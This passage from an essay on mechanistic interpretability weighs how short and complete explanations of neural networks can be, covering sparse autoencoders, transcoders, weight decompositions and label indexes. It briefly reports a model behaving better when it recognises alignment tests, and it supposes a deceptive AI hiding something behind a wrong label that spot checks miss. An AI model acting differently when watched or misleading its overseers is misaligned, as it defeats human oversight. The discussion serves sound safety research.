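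Because the neurons are known, the model can be used to score other methods. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving each the correct number of latents and of active latents. They then found the latent most similar to each neuron's output direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder, compared with a calculated value of about 0.24 for 8,192 random directions. The autoencoder left only 3.8% of the variance unexplained, so low error and the correct sparsity did not guarantee that its latents matched the neurons.

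The transcoder has the advantage of receiving the MLP's input, and its form resembles that of the MLP it imitates. But it remained better when the researchers changed its sparsity rule so that their forms no longer matched. This is good evidence for learning a step in the computation instead of only its result, although it comes from one layer of a very small model.

The same model shows how neurons can become entangled. The researchers trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. By their measure, most of each original neuron's influence went to about 20 new neurons, and each new neuron combined about 150 original ones. One of them mixed body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. Compressing the network shortened its description but made it harder to read, so description length alone doesn't measure understanding.

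It is unclear how far these results apply to larger models. This model is too small to have much world knowledge or abstract reasoning, and its neurons represent things like character states and simple story conventions.

### A minimal set of controls

A claim that an explanation is simpler than a network, or simpler than another explanation, should come with at least these controls:

1. Score the one-part network and the lookup table with the same formula and tests. If either beats the proposed explanation, the formula has left out a cost.
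2. Find a neuron circuit for the same behaviour, allowing the same loss of accuracy and copying the same attention patterns and errors from the original network.
3. Calculate the length of a principal-components code with the same error.
4. Apply the method to a randomised network whose weights have the same scale, and include a measure of how abstract the parts are.
5. Train versions with a random encoder and a random decoder on the same data, using several seeds, and report the gap on each metric separately.
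6. For a new method, check whether it recovers the parts of a network that is sparse by design.

The fifth control follows the checklist that Korznikov and colleagues propose, which also includes the decoder kept near random. Training one of their autoencoders took about 12 hours on a single GPU, so all three random versions would add about 36 hours per layer for each seed. They say the same controls would work for transcoders, but they have not run them on transcoders and don't claim the gaps would be the same size.

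## Must an explanation compress the whole network, or only the parts in question?

How much of the network an explanation must compress depends on the question. An explanation of one prediction can omit most of the network, but a claim that the network will never do something has to cover every part that might do it. Researchers disagree about which kind of question to try to answer. Those who favor ambitious interpretability want a complete account of how a network works, while those who favor pragmatic interpretability look for whatever partial understanding helps with a specific problem.

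### The case for understanding everything

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares fully understanding a network to having a debugger, which shows programmers a program's internal state as it runs. Without one, programmers insert print statements, and each experiment gives them only a few bits of information, which can be misleading. He thinks understanding the mechanism is most valuable when a model's behaviour is ambiguous, such as when it might be scheming. He also expects methods that researchers understand to be more likely to keep working on future AI systems, or at least to show warning signs before they fail.

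Gao points to progress on circuits. A circuit published in 2022 for identifying the indirect object of a sentence had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and left out the MLPs. OpenAI's weight-sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the newer circuits come from networks trained to be easy to interpret. He also says that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests of understanding that researchers can devise.

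A partial account can't establish what a network will never do. Suppose researchers explain a network's behaviour on a billion randomly chosen tokens and never see it do a certain dangerous thing. If the tokens are independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the dangerous behaviour occurs less than about once in 330 million tokens. It could still occur 3,000 times in a trillion tokens of use, and more often if users try to provoke it.

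Studying one part at a time can also give the wrong answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe an experiment on a brain area that mice use to plan movements. Each hemisphere has one. When researchers briefly silenced one, its activity pattern quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the mouse had to move. Someone who tested only one side might have concluded that planning doesn't depend on this area. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later parts of the network can partly compensate, to a degree that varies from input to input.

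A commenter on Gao's post considers a complete account unattainable because no person can hold all the detail that an AI system has learned about the world. Looking up only the detail relevant to a given question would not be enough, since a perfect answer also requires an argument that nothing elsewhere in the system invalidates it, and that argument involves all the detail again. The commenter used to be more optimistic about settling for good heuristic arguments, but now thinks that effects like self-repair make even those difficult in practice.

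### A paragraph for a terabyte

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that we shouldn't expect a short account of today's advanced models, whose weights take up terabytes. Condensing a model's behaviour into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, would mean compressing it by a factor of at least a billion, which they think is unlikely to be possible. If it were, they say, the model itself could probably be far simpler and more efficient.

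Some proponents of representation engineering accept that researchers can shorten the account considerably by keeping only the core features. But much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers, and the risks are often in these edge cases. These proponents would rather start from higher-level properties, as meteorologists do when they predict the weather without tracing every molecule. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to monitor or change a model's behaviour.

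A commenter on *sparsify a mechanistic interpretability research agenda* expects a full explanation to be about as long as the network, so a 10-terabyte model would need a 10-terabyte manual, or about 3.3 billion pages at 3,000 characters a page. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the behaviour of an advanced AI may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the most efficient way to predict what it will do is to run it.

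These are good arguments against an explanation that is both short and complete. The facts a network has memorised are enough to set a minimum length for a complete explanation. But a short explanation would make the network unnecessary only if it were complete. "The model gives this answer because it recognised the question from a test" takes about 70 characters, and nobody could build a model from it. Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep the same overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. They use this to argue that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part, but it also suggests that some of the terabytes are redundant, though far too few to reduce the model to a paragraph.

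Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the view that faithful explanations become too complex to use as systems grow. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. Hendrycks and Hiscott regard it as an unproven assumption that there are processes simple enough for people to grasp.

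The comparison with biology doesn't answer the argument about size, because biologists have no short account of a whole organism either. They understand the heart well enough to repair it without a complete description of the liver, which supports studying parts more than it supports expecting the whole to be simple.

### Reading a program one function at a time

A long account can be usable if each part makes sense separately. Suppose a program has a million lines, divided into functions of 30 lines, and each function uses five others. To answer a question that involves ten functions, a programmer reads 300 lines, plus a one-line description of each of up to 50 other functions. The programmer doesn't need to read the other 99.96% of the program, so its total length hardly matters.

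The idea that networks might be readable in this way goes back to the Circuits research programme, which Chris Olah and colleagues began in 2020. According to Barez and colleagues, it treated networks as compositions of interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. Bushnaq and colleagues also assume that networks are modular, with distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. They say that if every mechanism were equally active on every input, nobody could split a network into functional units.

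The comparison with a program works only if the parts have few connections. Programmers limit what each function can read and change, but almost every part of a transformer can read from and write to the residual stream. The 9,972 live subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues found in their small language model form about 50 million pairs, and any pair might interact. Their preliminary look at how subcomponents combine inside MLP neurons suggests the interactions are simpler than the worst case. They suspect this is because a part with many interactions would be hard to remove safely, but they say the evidence is far from definitive.

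Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why its interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. In a companion post, the team says that researchers don't need near-complete understanding to have a significant impact. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction representing this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

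If the activations have 10,000 entries, that direction takes 80,000 bits at 8 bits each, about as many as three pages of text. This short description corrected a false conclusion about a commercial model. But the intervention only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% may not be the rate for a model that never suspects a test. The direction also doesn't describe other reasons the model might behave differently in use.

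The DeepMind team also questions the usual way of scoring dictionaries. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs with less error at the same sparsity, but couldn't tell what the lower error was good for. It now recommends measuring progress on tasks that stand in for a real goal, such as finding a secret trained into a model. The same criticism applies to description length, because a code that is 10% shorter at the same error is an improvement only if it helps someone do something.

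*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this standard favours the wrong work. Researchers judge methods that examine a network's internals against simpler methods that take less effort. The work that survives is whatever beats the simpler methods, even if other work would have led to a better understanding.

In his introduction to a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, Rob Wiblin suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be good enough if other techniques fill the gaps. A partial account that met this standard would give an 81% chance of detecting a given concept on any one occasion. If a model has to use the concept ten times to carry out a plan, and misses are independent for the concepts the account covers, the chance of detecting it at least once rises to almost exactly 90%. Further uses can't raise the chance above 90%,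 because the account leaves out the other 10% of concepts altogether.

### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Sparse dictionaries have lost to simpler methods on several practical tests. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that those tests all started from a concept the researchers had already chosen. In one set of 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier trained on autoencoder latents did no better than one trained on the original activations. This makes sense, because a reconstruction contains less information than the original. Asking for a chosen concept in the prompt also steered a model towards it better than using an autoencoder did.

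Dictionaries have done better when researchers were trying to find the concept itself. For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on news headlines. An autoencoder trained on headlines provides a list of candidates, such as "Protests or actions of dissent", and the researcher checks which ones predict clicks. The concept can already be known to science, as long as the researcher couldn't have specified it in advance.

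The description length of such a discovery includes the bits needed to pick the concept from the list. Picking one of 25,000 latents takes 14.6 bits, so a concept should shorten the description of the clicks by more than 14.6 bits before researchers take it seriously. A smaller reduction may be a coincidence, because at the usual 5% significance level, about 1,250 of the latents would appear to predict clicks even if none did. With 30 million latents, the choice takes 24.8 bits, so a larger dictionary offers more candidates but requires more evidence for each one.

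For this purpose, the dictionary only has to contain the useful concept and make it recognisable. It doesn't have to be shorter than the network or cover most of what the network represents. The DeepMind team reached a similar view of autoencoders. It has deprioritised fundamental research on them, but Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 hoping it would still be a useful tool.

### Adding local accounts together

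Another commenter on Gao's post, a mathematician, asks whether researchers might find a valid explanation for every small region of the data but none for all of it. A made-up network shows how this could happen. It takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs the larger one by computing b + ReLU(a − b). "The output is a" is a short, exact explanation for the inputs 3 and 1, as is "the output is b" for 1 and 3. But adding the two explanations gives a + b, or 4, which is wrong for both pairs of inputs. To use them together, we need a rule for choosing between them, and that rule is the same comparison between a and b that the network was built to make.

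Now suppose we split the network into a part P, which passes on b, and a part Q, which adds ReLU(a − b). When a = 3 and b = 1, we need both parts, which give 1 + 2 = 3. When a = 1 and b = 3, P alone gives 3, and leaving Q in place adds 0. The same two parts explain both inputs, and we don't have to choose between them because the network itself sets Q's output to 0 when Q isn't needed.

Bushnaq and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of parts needed for inputs x₁ and x₂, and let f(x | S) be the output when only the parts in S are present. The explanations can be combined if

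$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

Adding parts that an input doesn't use must leave the output for that input practically unchanged. Researchers could then start by explaining the network's behaviour on single texts, combine those explanations into accounts of narrow behaviours such as closing brackets, and continue until they had explained the whole network.

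The condition also limits the length of the combined account. In VPD, each token needs about 205 parts, so separate accounts of 100 tokens list about 20,500 parts in total. If all live parts were equally common and independent, only about 8,700 of those would be distinct. The combined account can't exceed the 9,972 live parts, however many tokens it covers, while explanations that can't be combined have no such limit.

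It is unclear whether VPD meets the condition well enough. An adversary can ruin its predictions by removing parts marked as unnecessary, but the adversary can choose any combination of those parts, whereas combining explanations of different texts only adds parts that the other texts use. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future versions could focus training on combinations of this kind. A more direct test of whether local explanations can be combined would be to measure the damage to predictions as researchers add the parts for ten, a hundred or a thousand other texts.

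Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that an account can leave out slight interference from inactive parts, because it matters only in extremely rare cases. These cases are unusual combinations of removed parts, which would never occur in an intact network. They differ from the edge cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott warn against neglecting, which are unusual inputs to the intact network. An explanation could be adequate for those combinations and still fail badly on unusual inputs.

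Combined explanations of individual inputs still cover only the inputs that someone has explained, so a collection of attribution graphs leaves out any mechanism those inputs don't use. The parts of a weight decomposition, plus a small remainder, add up to the original weights. Such a mechanism must therefore be somewhere in the parts or the remainder, where researchers could look for it.

### The length of one answer

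Much of this dispute becomes clearer if we measure the description length of an answer to one question. Suppose a decomposition has C parts and the answer to question q depends on m of them. Then the length is approximately

$$L(q) = \log_2\binom{C}{m} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell_i + R(q)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the relevant parts. The second adds up the lengths of their descriptions, where ℓᵢ is the length of one part's weights or label. R(q) is the number of bits needed to show that the remaining parts don't change the answer.

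The table applies this to VPD for a question that depends on 20 of the 9,972 live parts. The amounts are calculated assuming 8 bits per weight or character and eight six-character words per label.

| What the reader receives | Bits |
|---|---|
| The positions of the 20 parts | 205 |
| The labels of the 20 parts | 7,700 |
| The weights of the 20 parts | 246,000 to 614,000 |
| The labels of all live parts | 3.8 million |
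| The original 24 matrices | 224 million |

Even with the weights included, the answer is about 400 to 900 times shorter than the matrices. This is the best case for local explanations, but it leaves out R(q).

For a question about one prompt, R(q) can be close to zero if the reader has the network, because the reader can remove the other parts and check whether the output stays the same. This check isn't enough for a claim about every possible input, and R(q) may then be as long as the description of everything else. Ambitious and pragmatic researchers have different questions in mind, so they could agree on every other number in the table and still disagree about whether 20 parts are a sufficient answer.

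The size of R(q) also depends on the decomposition. If unused parts never interfered with the parts in use, researchers could show this once and rely on it for many questions. For each question, they would then only have to establish which parts are in use. This is why the condition for combining explanations links local accounts to global ones. Without that condition, researchers would have to check the unused parts again for each new question.

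The length of an explanation also depends on how accurate it needs to be. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a decomposition with an adjustable level of detail, in which the least important parts drop out first. A reader could use five parts to get a rough idea of why the model closed a bracket, or fifty to edit that behaviour.

### Thirty million labels

The 205 bits that identify the relevant parts are enough only if someone already knows which parts those are. Otherwise someone has to search for them, usually by reading labels. This is manageable for a small model, but the cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents to search.

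Peng and colleagues list 30 example labels from three dictionaries, ranging from "Rabbit" to "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". They average about 30 characters. At that length, 30 million labels have 900 million characters, or 7.2 billion bits without compression, as much as the weights of a network with 900 million parameters at 8 bits each. The labels would fill 300,000 printed pages, and a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take about five years to read them once.

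With a good index, nobody would need to read every label to find a latent. Suppose a tree divides the latents into 100 groups, each group into 100 smaller ones, and so on. Four levels are enough for 100 million latents, so finding one requires reading at most 400 labels, or about four pages. The group labels add only about 1% to the total. Modularity similarly helps a programmer find the right function in a large program by following the names of folders and files.

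However, the index works only if each group's label covers everything in it. If a latent for writing malware is in a group labelled "computer maintenance", a reader looking for dangerous behaviour will miss it. A reliable index is therefore a compressed, though shallow, account of the whole network, and readers need some global structure of this kind to find local explanations.

The labels are probably too short. Ameisen and colleagues found with their attribution graphs that a typical label is much too broad to account for when its latent is active. Doubling the labels' length would bring the total to 14.4 billion bits, and they might still be inaccurate. Leo Gao suggests a demanding test in which someone predicts a latent's activations from its explanation alone, puts the predicted values into the network, and checks whether the network still performs as well. Labels that passed this test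 for every latent could replace the encoder.

### If the reader is an AI system

An AI system could read all 30 million labels without an index, although they are too long for a person to use. They come to about 200 million tokens, assuming four tokens for every three words. At 10,000 tokens a second, one system would take under six hours, and a thousand copies could divide the work and finish in about 20 seconds.

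The description might not need labels if its reader is an AI system. Ayonrinde and colleagues required each latent to be understandable on its own because people can't learn millions of special combinations. An AI system could look up the combinations relevant to a question and work directly with the numbers instead of English approximations. A shorter code might then be the better explanation for an AI reader, even if a person would find it too entangled to understand.

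If we put no limit on the reader's computation, the best explanation of a network would be its own weights, because the reader could answer any question about the network's outputs by running it on every possible input. For an AI reader, it makes more sense to measure how much computation an explanation saves. This is close to ARC's test, in which an explanation has to help an algorithm beat sampling in the same computing time.

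The person who asked the question still has to decide whether to believe the answer. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that systems that translate activations into English can hallucinate the thoughts researchers want to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence. A false answer can be as short as a true one, so the message should include evidence the person can check without repeating all of the AI system's work.

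One option is to spot-check the labels. If an AI system bases its answer on 1,000 labels and 10% of them are wrong, a person who checks 50 at random has only a 0.5% chance of finding no mistakes. This takes a few hours instead of five years. But if only one label is wrong, the same check has a 95% chance of missing it, and one wrong label would be enough for a deceptive system to hide something.
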